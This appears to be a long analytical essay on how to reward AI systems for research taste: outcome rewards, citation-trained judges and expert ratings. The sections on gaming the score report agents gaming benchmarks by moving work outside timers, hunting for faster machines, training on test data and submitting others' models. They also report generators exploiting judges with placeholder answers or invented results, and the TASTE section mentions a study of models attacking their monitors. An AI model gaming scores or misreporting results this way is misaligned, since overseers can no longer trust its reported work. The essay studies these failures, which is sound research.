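In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) chose not to use measured results as a reward. They argue that solutions found by optimizing a benchmark tend not to be useful elsewhere, and that a system can learn to game a scoring rule fixed in advance. The transfer that Lin and colleagues found counts against the first objection, at least for closely related tasks. Their experience also complicates the second, because their model learned to game another model's judgments, and using measured results fixed the problem.

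Falck and colleagues trained an agent called Faraday to reproduce figures from published papers. Faraday receives a paper with one results figure blacked out and has an hour and a seventh of a GPU to reproduce it. It usually can't repeat the original experiment in full, so it has to design a smaller one that still tests the same claim. Faraday is a version of Qwen3.6-27B that can hand coding work to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

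Its reward came from other AI models. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a marking scheme for each task, following short instructions from the researchers and without seeing the missing figure. GPT-5.5 then examined Faraday's code, its record of work and the original figure, and gave a score from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
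- whether the experiment really tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether it acted honestly

The reward was the average of the five scores. Late in training, GPT-5.5 judged each attempt three times to reduce noise, and marked which of Faraday's steps deserved the most credit. When the researchers switched off this credit, training collapsed after about 50 steps.

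Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks it had trained on, and on 60% of unseen tasks from papers applying AI to other sciences. Automatically rewriting GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds barely narrowed the gap.

Some of what Faraday learned looks a lot like experimental taste. In one task, a network failed to train, and Codex tried to set its weights by hand to produce the expected output. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. For a figure from a materials science paper, Faraday repeated each measurement five times and reported the spread, while the best attempt by GPT-5.5 used a single run. The strongest human contestants in *TasteVal* had the same habit of repeating measurements. However, replicating a paper gives no practice in choosing problems, because the question is already set.

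The main weakness of these results is that the same judge, GPT-5.5, was used to train Faraday and to grade the final comparison, so Faraday may partly have learned to produce whatever GPT-5.5 rates highly. Falck and colleagues compared the judge's rankings with those of researchers who had PhDs or were working toward them. In 41 comparisons where the judge put Faraday far ahead, the researchers ranked it above both rivals 29 times. Because they picked only cases where the judge strongly favored Faraday, this doesn't show whether people prefer its work on average. On ten tasks selected because two versions of the AI judge disagreed, the correlation between the judge's rankings and people's was only 0.19, where 1 means identical order. The correlation between two people was 0.30, so people didn't agree closely with each other either.

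Faraday belongs at degree (b), even though no person scored its attempts during training. Its reward is a rating, by a language model trained on human writing, of how well an experiment matches published human work. People also chose the papers, wrote the instructions behind the marking schemes and inspected every task.

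## The case for rewarding gains in the trained model's ability

A takeoff depends on AI systems producing more capable AI systems. Downstream capability gain, which is how much an idea improves the model trained with it, comes closest to rewarding this directly. Si and colleagues used a narrow version when they scored post-training ideas by how well a small model trained with them solved math problems. A full version would cover every choice that shapes a model, including its data, practice tasks and reward, and would measure the result on tests the researcher had never seen.

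Like other outcome rewards, a reward for gains in the trained model's ability doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the idea. It also matches the AI Futures Model, where the value of taste is the progress it produces. A system trained this way would practice the skill that a takeoff requires, so if the training worked, the system could help train its own successor.

### An agent that learns to train models

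The clearest public test is a pair of nested training loops that Dan Austin, a software engineer, released in July 2026. Austin, writing under a username as Danau5tin, in *ai-trains-ai trainer agent*, describes an outer agent whose whole job is to train smaller models. The agent is a version of Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters. Each attempt goes as follows:

1. The agent receives a task, such as teaching a small model to handle queries that take several steps.
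2. It writes a complete training plan, with the data, the small model's reward and the training settings. It also picks the starting model, which has either 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters.
3. A program checks that the plan is valid. The small model then trains on real GPUs with GRPO.
4. A hidden test measures what the small model can do, and the result goes into the outer agent's reward.

The agent gets one training run per plan and can't revise the plan after seeing the result. *AI Trains AI*, an analysis of the project, gives the reward as

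reward = 0.60 × inner results + 0.35 × validation efficiency + 0.05 × training speed

Inner results combine the small model's test score with its gain over the better of the two untrained models. Validation efficiency depends on plans passing the check.

Over 54 steps and about 1,750 GPU jobs, the reward rose from around zero to a peak of 0.627 at step 50, then fell to 0.549 by the end. Only about a tenth of that rise came from better-trained models. The score for inner results rose from about 0.30 to 0.41, which added 0.066 to the reward. If each part of the reward runs from 0 to 1, an agent that always submitted valid, fast plans would earn 0.40 whatever the small models learned. The agent mainly learned to write plans that ran, much as Si and colleagues' model learned to avoid crashes.

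The agent also learned some things about training. The share of jobs that started from the larger model rose from 42% to 95%, and the share of plans that changed the advanced settings rose from 21% to about 78%. But the agent could look up how both untrained models scored, so choosing the stronger one took little insight.

Austin kept one type of task, sorting incident reports, out of the training. The average reward on it rose from 0.399 before training to 0.545 at step 34, then fell to 0.492 at step 54. Each average covers only ten attempts, and the reward includes credit for valid plans, so the overall gain is weak evidence that the agent learned anything general about training models.

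The experiment is at degree (c). People chose the types of task, wrote the hidden tests and the reward formula, picked the two starting models and set the budget. They also had to notice when the tests were broken. In an earlier version, a bug kept the tool-use component, worth 0.4 of the score, from ever registering, but the reward still rose. Austin threw out those checkpoints and started again.

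*RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* describes a longer run on a narrower task. Qwen3-14B learned over 495 steps to edit one script that trains a small language model, and the small model's prediction error determined the reward.

### A learning rule shaped by its results

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Nature*, 2025) used the performance of trained agents to shape a learning algorithm directly. Their system makes no written proposals, so a reviewer has nothing to rate.

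A reinforcement learning agent changes its weights according to an update rule, which researchers normally write as an equation. Oh and colleagues replaced the equation with a randomly initialized neural network and had a large population of agents learn with it, each in its own environment. They computed a meta-gradient, which gives the direction to change each of the network's weights so that the agents perform better. A meta-gradient carries far more information than a single reward for a whole attempt.

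They first developed the rule on 57 Atari games. It also worked in two collections of environments not used in its development. A second version, developed on all 103 environments, worked in three further games. Across these benchmarks, the rules matched or beat the best existing ones, and they still worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than those used in development. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to apply lessons from small experiments to large ones.

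However, this method produces a better algorithm rather than a better researcher, because the update rule can't propose or interpret experiments. People decided to improve the update rule and chose environments with built-in scores. The method also requires the rule to be made of adjustable numbers. A plan to collect different data, written in English, has no such numbers, so a system that proposes plans still has to learn from rewards.

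### Whether small gains survive at scale

A frontier training run is far too expensive to repeat thousands of times, so in practice the reward has to come from small models. But an idea that helps a small model may do little for a large one.

Optimizers, the procedures that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights, are a good example. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten alternatives with the standard optimizer, AdamW. To reach the same error, AdamW needed 1.4 times as much data as the best alternatives in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as much in models with 1.2 billion. Muon, one of the alternatives, was best with ordinary amounts of data, but two others overtook it when models trained on eight times as much.

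Wen and colleagues also found that many published speedups came from weak baselines. Tuning only the learning rate made one popular recipe twice as fast. A reward measured against an untuned baseline would count that tuning as a discovery.

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports almost the same ranking of optimizers at 210 million parameters as at 124 million. The larger model is less than twice the size of the smaller one, so this suggests only that rankings hold over small increases in model size.

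Small tests can also underrate ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the Transformer with the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one step at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The paper also examines the "Chinchilla" finding that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Following it makes little difference in small models but saves more and more compute as models grow.

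A reward based on small training runs would have favored the Transformer, but too weakly, and might have given no credit for the Chinchilla finding. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, on a logarithmic scale, these two advances account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain between 2017 and 2023. They also extrapolated this estimate from small runs, since their models had at most 29 million parameters.

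### A benchmark that demands general improvements

One response is to reward only improvements that hold up in several settings. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 140 tasks built on this principle, across 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, an agent tries to improve one component, such as a training objective, and the result is tested in at least three settings, which may differ in dataset, environment or model size.

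Within each setting, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The task score is the geometric mean across settings, which punishes uneven results. A method that scores 60 in all three settings gets 60. One that scores 90, 90 and 10 gets

(90 × 90 × 10)^(1/3) ≈ 43

although its ordinary average is 63. Where Lyu and colleagues had to shrink an experiment to make it affordable, they required the small version to rank the existing human methods in their published order. This is a sensible check, but it relies on larger experiments that people have already run, and it can't guarantee that a new kind of method will scale as the old ones did.

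The best human methods averaged 42.6. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent tested on the full set, averaged 28.1 on its first test and 36.0 after up to three tests. Newer models would probably do better, but how the agents failed matters more here than their exact scores.

In one experiment, Lyu and colleagues trained a model on a single problem using TTT-Discover, a method from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, and rewarded it on only two of the three settings. Scores on those two held steady or rose, while performance on the hidden setting fell. This happened less often when agents revised their methods without training. Most of those agents, especially the strong ones, narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar settings as they revised. So agents can find improvements that carry over to new settings, but training hard on a few settings can make a model overfit to them.

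Another experiment tested whether agents could use small runs wisely. On five language-model tasks, an agent could swap its first two full tests, at 345 million parameters, for tests on smaller models, down to 51 million. With the same amount of text, training the largest model takes as much compute as training nearly seven of the smallest. Four of the five agents ended up with worse final methods. The fifth, GPT-5.4, improved, and it used little of its budget.

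Working out which small experiments predict large ones is part of experimental taste, and those agents were bad at it. Whoever designs a reward based on small runs must already have made that judgment.

### Who gets the credit for a large run

Developers could avoid the problem of scale by rewarding ideas based on the results of large runs. But a large run combines many changes and produces one model, so it is hard to tell which changes helped.

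Suppose a company can afford five large runs a year and puts ten new changes into each. Suppose also that each change is equally likely to add a point to the final score or take one away, and that there is no other noise. At the end of the year, the company has five scores for 50 changes.

A helpful change has a 50% chance of being in a run that comes out ahead overall, because the other nine changes must add up to something positive. A harmful change has a 25% chance, since it needs at least six of the other nine to be helpful. So when a run comes out ahead, the probability that any particular change in it was helpful is

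0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.25) ≈ 2/3

Before the run, each proposal had a 1/2 chance of helping. If the run wins, GRPO would reinforce all ten proposals equally, including the three or four that probably did harm. These errors would average out over thousands of runs, because good changes would turn up in winning runs more often, but they mostly don't average out over five.

The usual remedy is an ablation, in which researchers add or remove one change and measure the difference. This gives each change its own score, but the scores don't necessarily combine to match the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from their separate experiments, they predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the changes together produced a 7.9-fold improvement. Rewards based on the separate gains would have been almost three times as large as the combined gain justified.

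For example, suppose change A alone halves the compute needed, change B alone also halves it, and the two together cut it to a third. If A comes first, it gets credit for a factor of 2 and B for only 1.5, and the reverse if B comes first. A fair split gives each √3, or about 1.73, but it requires results for all four combinations (neither change, A alone, B alone and both). Ten changes have 1,024 combinations. Removing each of the ten in turn takes only 11 runs, including the one with all ten changes, but at five runs a year that is still more than two years' worth. It also gives too little credit to changes whose effects overlap.

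Using small models makes ablations practical, but it brings back the doubt about whether results hold for larger models. A company would probably score individual ideas with small runs and occasionally use large runs to check whether those scores can be trusted. Choosing which ideas to include in a large run would still require taste.

### Gaming the score

The argument so far depends on a higher score meaning a better model or method, but agents often find ways to raise the score without improving either. The CIFAR-10 speedrun is a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on a single A100 GPU. In 2026, testers gave Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five attempts each to beat the record of 1.98 seconds, with 100 million tokens per attempt.

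Only Fable beat it. Its best recipe took 1.828 seconds, a real improvement of 7.6%. The main idea was to train on images shrunk to 24 × 24 pixels, move up to 28 × 28 after a few passes through the data, and finish at the full 32 × 32. This made the early steps so much faster that total training time fell, even though the recipe needed slightly more steps. Contestants in speedruns on larger images had used this technique for years, but it was missing from the public CIFAR entries. Fable tried some form of it in four of its five attempts. The other two models had the same idea but never tested it.

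Fable's improvement looked much larger during the contest, at 22.0%. Fable had moved some of the data preparation outside the timed part of the run. It had also resubmitted near-identical code in the hope of getting a faster machine, and in one recipe it waited 60 untimed seconds to let the GPU cool down. Much of this started after Fable had finished what it regarded as the real work and received an automatic message to keep improving. Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure to keep improving for thousands of steps.

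The testers counted setup time in every recipe's total, fixed the type of machine, averaged times over many machines, audited the code and timed the final recipe 200 times. Some of this required judgment, because even in a contest about a single number, people had to decide what the number should measure. Fable seemed to think that preparing the data in advance was fair, but in its notes it distinguished the cooling and the hunt for fast machines from "genuine" speedups.

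Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior in *PostTrainBench*, where the score was a trained model's ability. Their agents had ten hours on one GPU to improve a small language model on a given benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the developers' own trained versions.

It also broke the rules most often. An AI judge flagged it 12 times in 84 runs for contamination, which here means training on the test questions or material derived from them. In one case it copied test problems and renamed the functions. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, gave up on training and submitted a model the developer had already trained. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score, so cheating didn't raise the score if the judge caught it.

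An agent can also raise the score within the rules without producing the general ability that a takeoff needs. One agent trained a small Google model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67%. Google had trained its version for many uses, whereas the agent optimized for only one. A reward for general ability would have to come from a wide range of tests, which would cost more to run.

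Warnings do little to prevent gaming. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with a shortcut hidden in the data. In one task, rows from the same source appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. Judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. An explicit rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment didn't lower it at all. These agents weren't being trained on the score, and training on it would have reinforced every successful shortcut.

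Prasad and colleagues could detect the false gains because they kept a second test without the shortcut. On the tasks scored by accuracy, the typical hacked run scored 25 percentage points lower on the second test than on the public one, while the typical honest run scored half a point lower. Hidden tests work well against this kind of cheating. Austin's outer agent was also rewarded for results on questions it never saw.

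A test that supplies rewards doesn't stay fully hidden, though, because each reward reveals a little about what the test contains. The safest check is a separate set of tests that is never used in training, like Austin's incident reports. People can use the results to see that the reward has gone wrong, but once they use them to choose between versions of the system, these tests also begin to shape what the system learns. Training on capability gains therefore needs a steady supply of new tests, and somebody still has to judge what a better model should be able to do, even if nobody has to judge the research ideas.

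## The case for learning taste from the published record

The scientific literature contains millions of research ideas and a rough record of which ones other researchers built on. A developer can train on that record without running experiments or asking people to rate proposals. A paper's influence also depends partly on whether its authors chose a problem that others cared about, so the record reflects problem selection, which outcome rewards mostly leave out.

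Citations also have an advantage over expert ratings. An expert rates an idea before anyone has tried it, whereas citations build up as other researchers use the method and find out whether it works, so a citation count contains some information about results from many labs. A model that could predict in 2024 which new papers the field would rely on in 2027 would have better foresight than most of the people whose citations it learned from. Training on human judgments therefore doesn't necessarily limit a system to the level of a typical human judge.

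Tong and colleagues, who ran the largest test of this approach, trace it to the philosopher David Hume. Hume thought that when good critics agree, their opinion sets the standard for everyone else.

### From citations to a reward

Tong and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback. They pair papers that differ in citation count, train a judge to pick the more cited one, and use the judge as the reward model for an idea generator.

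The pairs come from 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv through 2024. Raw citation counts favor older papers and crowded fields, so both papers in a pair belong to the same narrow subject category and appeared at about the same time. Their citation counts must differ by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count, which excludes a pair with 100 and 80 citations. Of the 720,341 resulting pairs, 83% are in physics and only about 10% in computer science.

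The judge reads both papers' titles, abstracts and publication dates, reasons in writing, and chooses one paper. It receives a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited paper and 0 otherwise, and GRPO compares eight attempts at each pair. A question about taste can then be scored against a known answer, much like a math problem.

In testing, the judge sees each pair in both orders and has to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. These are the results for the most accurate of the trained judges, which has 30 billion parameters:

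| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, held-out papers (1,000 pairs) | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 (904 pairs) | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR, a machine learning conference (611 pairs) | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Citations, biology preprints (160 pairs) | 65.0% | 70.6% |

Memorization can't explain all of the improvement. On papers that appeared after the underlying model was released, training still raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved in mathematics and physics.

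On the held-out papers, GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6%. The judge beat it by 11 pairs in 1,000, which I would call a tie.

In computer science, GPT-5.4 scored 87.5% and the judge 83.5%, but the judge made up for this in mathematics and physics. So for AI research, a general model predicted citations better than one trained to do so, although its training data may have included which papers became famous. The test pairs were also fairly easy, because one paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other.

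### Training the idea generator

The generator receives the title and abstract of a well-cited paper from 2025 and proposes a follow-up, also as a title and abstract. It writes eight proposals, and a smaller version of the judge compares each with the other seven. The reward is the share of comparisons that a proposal wins:

r_i = (1/(G−1)) Σ s(o_i, o_j), summed over every other proposal j

Here G is the number of proposals, and s(o_i, o_j) is 1 if proposal i beats proposal j and 0 if it loses. A proposal that wins five of its seven comparisons earns 5/7, or about 0.71.

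Comparing two ideas is easier than scoring one on its own. Rewarding each proposal by the share of comparisons it wins also ensures that rewards differ within a group, which GRPO needs in order to learn. Eight proposals can't all win equally often, since each would need to win three and a half of its seven comparisons. But the average reward in a group is always 0.5, regardless of the proposals' quality, so a developer can't tell from the reward whether the generator is improving.

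Tong and colleagues had GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on proposals from the generator before and after training. The trained 30-billion-parameter generator won 81.5% of the votes on seed papers from the training period and 83.0% on later ones. However, the three models were asked the same question as the judge used in training, which was which proposal would have more citations. The result shows that the generator learned to write proposals that language models other than its own judge favor, but it falls well short of showing that its ideas are good. The panel correctly predicted which paper had more citations in 84.4% of the benchmark's pairs, but those papers reported completed research, while the generator's proposals had not been carried out.

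In a control experiment, an untrained version of the judge supplied the reward, and the generator still won 73.0% of the votes on the first set of seed papers and 70.5% on the second. Most of the improvement over an even split therefore came without training the judge on citations.

### What an abstract gives away

An abstract usually reports how the research turned out. Judging a method after reading that it beat its rivals on five benchmarks is much easier than deciding, before the results are known, whether to try it.

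TastyBench, in December 2025, was an early attempt to measure taste by judging papers without their results. It took 38 papers from early 2024 that proposed reinforcement learning algorithms for language models and ranked them by citation velocity, the rate at which each paper gained citations over its first 15 months. A language model rewrote each abstract to describe the approach without the results, and other models compared the descriptions in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the citation ranking, and longer descriptions of the methods barely helped.

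When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss results, its ranking correlated at 0.525 with the real one. The test was small, and every paper had at least 20 citations, so there were no obvious failures. The models also had no training for the task and are now about a year old.

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) removed results on a much larger scale, using a language model to extract only a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers. They sorted the papers into five levels by citation rate, from less than one citation every three years to 40 or more a year. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model predicted the exact level 48.0% of the time and was within one level 90.6% of the time. GPT-5, without training for the task, predicted the exact level 27.7% of the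 time. A model can therefore learn a good deal about how many citations an idea will attract from a description that leaves out the results.

Much of that information may come from the topic alone. Kale and colleagues also tested simple classifiers based on word frequencies, and one reached 34.5% accuracy from the research goal alone and 36.2% from the goal and the proposed solution together, so the solution added very little. A larger model can probably learn more from the solution, but they didn't test their larger model on goals alone.

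### Attempts at a less circular test

Kale and colleagues criticize Tong and colleagues for comparing papers with different goals, which lets popular topics and the wording of results influence the judge. Kale and colleagues' own generator writes four ideas for each goal, so GRPO can't reward it for being given a popular goal. They also trained the reward model and the generator on separate sets of papers, to make the generator less likely to exploit what the reward model had memorized.

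Their evaluation shows a language model the generated idea next to the idea that real researchers had for the same goal. The model then decides whether the generated idea is impactful by comparison. These are the percentages that passed:

| Evaluator | Untrained generator | After imitating real ideas | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
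| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority vote | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

All three evaluators preferred the generator that had learned from the citation reward, but they disagreed so much about how many ideas were impactful that the percentages mean little by themselves. The evaluation is also partly circular because a language model decides what counts as a success, even in a separate weighted score where a success counts for more if the real idea was highly cited.

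Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, used later papers to score ideas instead. A Llama model proposed 200 ideas about AI, half of them after searching the literature from before June 2023. Jiang then looked for similar papers among 27,589 from the following 30 months and scored each paper as

paper score = 0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if it appeared at a top conference

An idea receives the score of its best match, or 0 if nothing is similar enough. Ideas that drew on the literature averaged 0.297, about 2.5 times the 0.119 for the others. A language model that rated the same ideas out of 10 gave the two groups nearly equal averages, 7.44 and 7.40. A generator trained with those ratings as its reward would have earned almost nothing extra for reading the literature. Jiang warns that optimizing for such ratings could produce impressive but empty ideas. This warning applies less directly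 to judges trained on citations, but it does apply to the untrained language models that evaluated both citation-trained generators.

The scoring also has problems. The median idea that drew on the literature scored 0.403, about what an idea gets for resembling a rarely cited paper at a top conference. The Llama model's training data also ran until December 2023, six months into the test period, so it may have included some of the papers the model appeared to anticipate. Since both sets of ideas came from the same model, this casts more doubt on the scores than on the gap between the two sets.

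### Fame, fashion and novelty

Citations are human judgments in bulk, so this approach falls at degree (b), where training draws on stored human judgments. But these judgments already exist and cost almost nothing to use. Kale and colleagues put the cost of extracting ideas from 100,000 papers at about $75, whereas Gu and colleagues needed 2,000 ratings from each researcher whose preferences they wanted to learn.

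A more serious worry is that the judgments can reward fame. In one example, Tong and colleagues' judge compared Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models with a paper about extracting information from documents. The judge correctly predicted that the Gemini report would get more citations, partly because of Google's brand. This is good forecasting, but it gives a researcher little help in deciding what to work on.

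To see how much the judge relied on such cues, Tong and colleagues tested it on 541 pairs of papers. Both papers in each pair were linked to the same faculty member and came from the same subject category and quarter. Training still raised accuracy by at least 8 points, so the judge had learned more than which researchers are famous.

The influence of fashion on citation counts is harder to rule out. A paper that many researchers mention in passing can collect as many citations as one that halves the cost of training a model, although only the second speeds up AI research. Kale and colleagues removed 32,000 review papers, which mainly summarize other people's work, but many citations to ordinary papers are also made in passing.

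A reward based on the published record may also penalize originality. Among ideas that drew on the literature, Jiang found a correlation of −0.29 between an idea's score and a language model's rating of its novelty. Jiang attributes this to language models mistaking novel-sounding ideas for good ones, but the scoring itself must account for some of the correlation, since an original idea that nobody pursued scores 0.

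Jiang accepts this bias in exchange for a measure of whether ideas anticipate real research. That seems reasonable for a system meant to do ordinary research faster. The bias is a bigger problem for a superhuman AI researcher, which would need to find good ideas that people would have missed. Predicting research three years ahead is valuable, but a system trained this way learns to find only the kinds of ideas people were already moving towards.

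### Slow labels and missing ones

Citations take time to accumulate, so Kale and colleagues included no papers from after 2024 and counted citations in March 2026, when even the newest papers had been out for more than a year. A paper whose importance becomes clear only after a decade would still count as a failure.

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) describes a faster alternative, training on the tier of the journal that accepted a paper. This label is available as soon as the journal makes its decision. But it reflects the opinions of a few editors and referees, formed before other researchers have had much chance to use the work, so it lacks the main advantage citations have over expert ratings. Whether this method works outside the social sciences is an open question.

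Another reply is that a judge may not need recent labels. Tong and colleagues trained their judge only on papers through 2024, and it was as accurate on papers from 2025 as on older ones. But that test covers only one year of research at roughly the usual human pace. The judge's smaller gain on biology preprints suggests that its skill weakens on less familiar material, which could also happen if AI research changed very quickly.

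Citations provide no label for ideas that were never published, whether they are good ideas that nobody tried or bad ideas that failed in several labs. Experienced researchers learn a lot from such failures, but the papers a model trains on rarely describe them. An outcome reward can fill this gap because a system can test ideas that nobody has tried. The two kinds of reward could work together, with a citation-trained judge choosing which ideas are worth the compute.

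### Exploiting the judge

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) documents in unusual detail how an idea generator can exploit its judge. The generator received a research question from a conference paper and proposed a solution. A language model compared the proposal with the paper's abstract and gave a reward of 1 if the core method matched.

They tried more than fifty versions of the judge's instructions and found many forms of reward hacking. Some proposals were extremely long, and others were too vague to be useful. The strangest contained only a placeholder, such as "the answer part", instead of an idea. The judge had the question and the real abstract in its prompt, so it filled in the missing idea while reasoning. It then matched this idea to the abstract and gave the full reward.

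Salimi and colleagues replaced the single judge with two models that debate each proposal and a third that decides. They checked both versions against 177 examples that seven experts had labeled. The single judge's rewards were correct 85% of the time and the panel's were correct every time, but the panel rewarded only 30% of the proposals that deserved it.

Such strictness means the generator is rewarded less often. Suppose one proposal in ten deserves a reward and the generator writes a group of eight for each question. A judge that recognized every good proposal would reward at least one in 57% of groups (1 − 0.9⁸). A judge that recognized 30% of them would reward one in only 22% (1 − 0.97⁸), and the generator would learn nothing from the other groups. The panel's perfect record also rests on at most 53 approved examples, and a generator in training may find weaknesses that those examples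 don't reveal.

The sample ideas from the citation-trained generators have less blatant problems. One of Tong and colleagues' examples proposes a new training method and reports that it finds more correct answers in mathematics, coding and science, although nobody had run it. According to their summary of the votes, Gemini 3 Pro preferred this proposal partly because it was "better-branded". The untrained generator also invented results, so training didn't cause this, but the reward didn't discourage it either. In an example from Kale and colleagues about detecting fake faces, the untrained generator reported no benchmark results, while the trained one claimed state-of-the-art performance on two datasets.

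Separate penalties for unsupported claims and other weaknesses can help. Gu and colleagues compared their full system with a version that lacked most of these penalties. Both were trained with a reward model that had learned the preferences of GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. Terra still preferred the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons.

### Whether the ideas work

No published study appears to have tested experimentally whether ideas from a citation-trained generator work. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run such tests, and Kale and colleagues relied on language models to evaluate their generator's ideas.

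Salimi and colleagues had experts rate anonymous proposals for 30 open research questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained model scored higher than the untrained one on novelty (3.43 against 2.83) and expected effectiveness (3.38 against 2.93), but slightly lower on feasibility (3.13 against 3.29). The comparison somewhat favors the trained model because it chose the best of ten attempts.

The closest thing to a real test is *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models to imitate the published record, with no citation reward. They reconstructed 2,823 examples from machine learning papers published in 2024. Each example contained a research question, earlier papers that may have inspired the work, and a proposal that could have led to the published paper. They then scored new proposals by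 how closely they resembled papers from 2025. Training raised their largest model's score from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100. Graduate students compared its proposals with ones reconstructed from real papers and preferred each kind 25 times, with 10 ties.

Wang and colleagues gave two of the model's high-scoring proposals to a coding agent, which implemented them with a little human help. One was a prompting method that tries several styles of reasoning and picks an answer by agreement. It improved accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 4.17%. The other, which merges several specialized models into one, also beat the existing methods they compared it with.

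These two successes show that a model trained on the published record can produce ideas that work. They don't show that the training made such ideas more likely, because nobody ran low-scoring proposals or proposals from the untrained model for comparison. A better test would run a few hundred ideas from trained and untrained generators on an automated system like the one Si and colleagues built, and check whether the judge's top-ranked ideas also gave the best results.

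## The case that expert judgment is still needed

Testing the ideas from a citation-trained generator would show which ones work, but not which questions were worth an experiment. Whether a question was worth one depends on what else researchers could have done with the compute and on what people will need to know later. The case for expert judgment is that, for much research, the opinion of experienced people is the only available evidence of a question's worth.

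### Research without a score

Expert judgment is most clearly needed in AI safety work on future systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this work with research that makes models more capable, where a researcher can train a model, test it on a benchmark and try again. Nobody can safely put a very advanced model in a position to do serious harm just to see whether it does. Safety researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the system they care about.

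Bowkis and colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute say that choosing research directions is among the hardest tasks to supervise. Researchers in other sciences also make bad choices, but later work usually corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium thought to carry light, until experiments and special relativity led them to abandon it. In AI safety research, the correction might come only after a company has deployed a dangerous system.

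Some research questions can't be settled by experiment. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains 951 critiques of arguments on topics such as AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Experts rated each critique's strength and correctness, and their ratings take the place of an answer key.

This argument doesn't cover all safety research. Public benchmarks already measure failures such as deception and flattery. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten such failures, and the best methods reduced them significantly. Outcome rewards could teach taste for this kind of work, although someone still has to decide which failures to measure.

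### The TASTE benchmark

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models make the judgments that experiments can't settle. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted 93 research proposals from Anthropic's fellowship program, and the researchers added some questions of their own. Opus then wrote 80 proposals for each of the final 45 questions. Several rounds of filtering, mostly automatic, left three per question, or 135 in total.

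One of these proposals is to test whether an AI model can more easily attack the system that monitors it after seeing side effects of the monitoring, such as delays. A small team could measure the difference in attack success within a few months. But the importance of the result depends on what future models will try to do, which the experiment can't show.

Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, rated the proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher) and reported their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The process took about ten minutes per proposal.

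Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, preferences a researcher held with strong confidence matched those of researchers outside the pair 68% of the time. Requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores raised agreement to 83%, but left only 18 comparisons.

To get more pairs, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions. They kept only confident, post-discussion preferences with a two-point gap and used no proposal more than ten times, which left 92 pairs. To estimate human agreement, they drew a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the original rater, then checked whether the same proposal scored higher. It did 77% of the time across the 85 pairs without ties. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where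 one outside researcher had scored both proposals.

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested. It chose the researchers' favorite 60% of the time at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. The other models all scored within the range that guessing could produce.

Fable was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, but on only about four of the other 18. Models tended to favor whichever proposal answered the question more directly, even though they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points.

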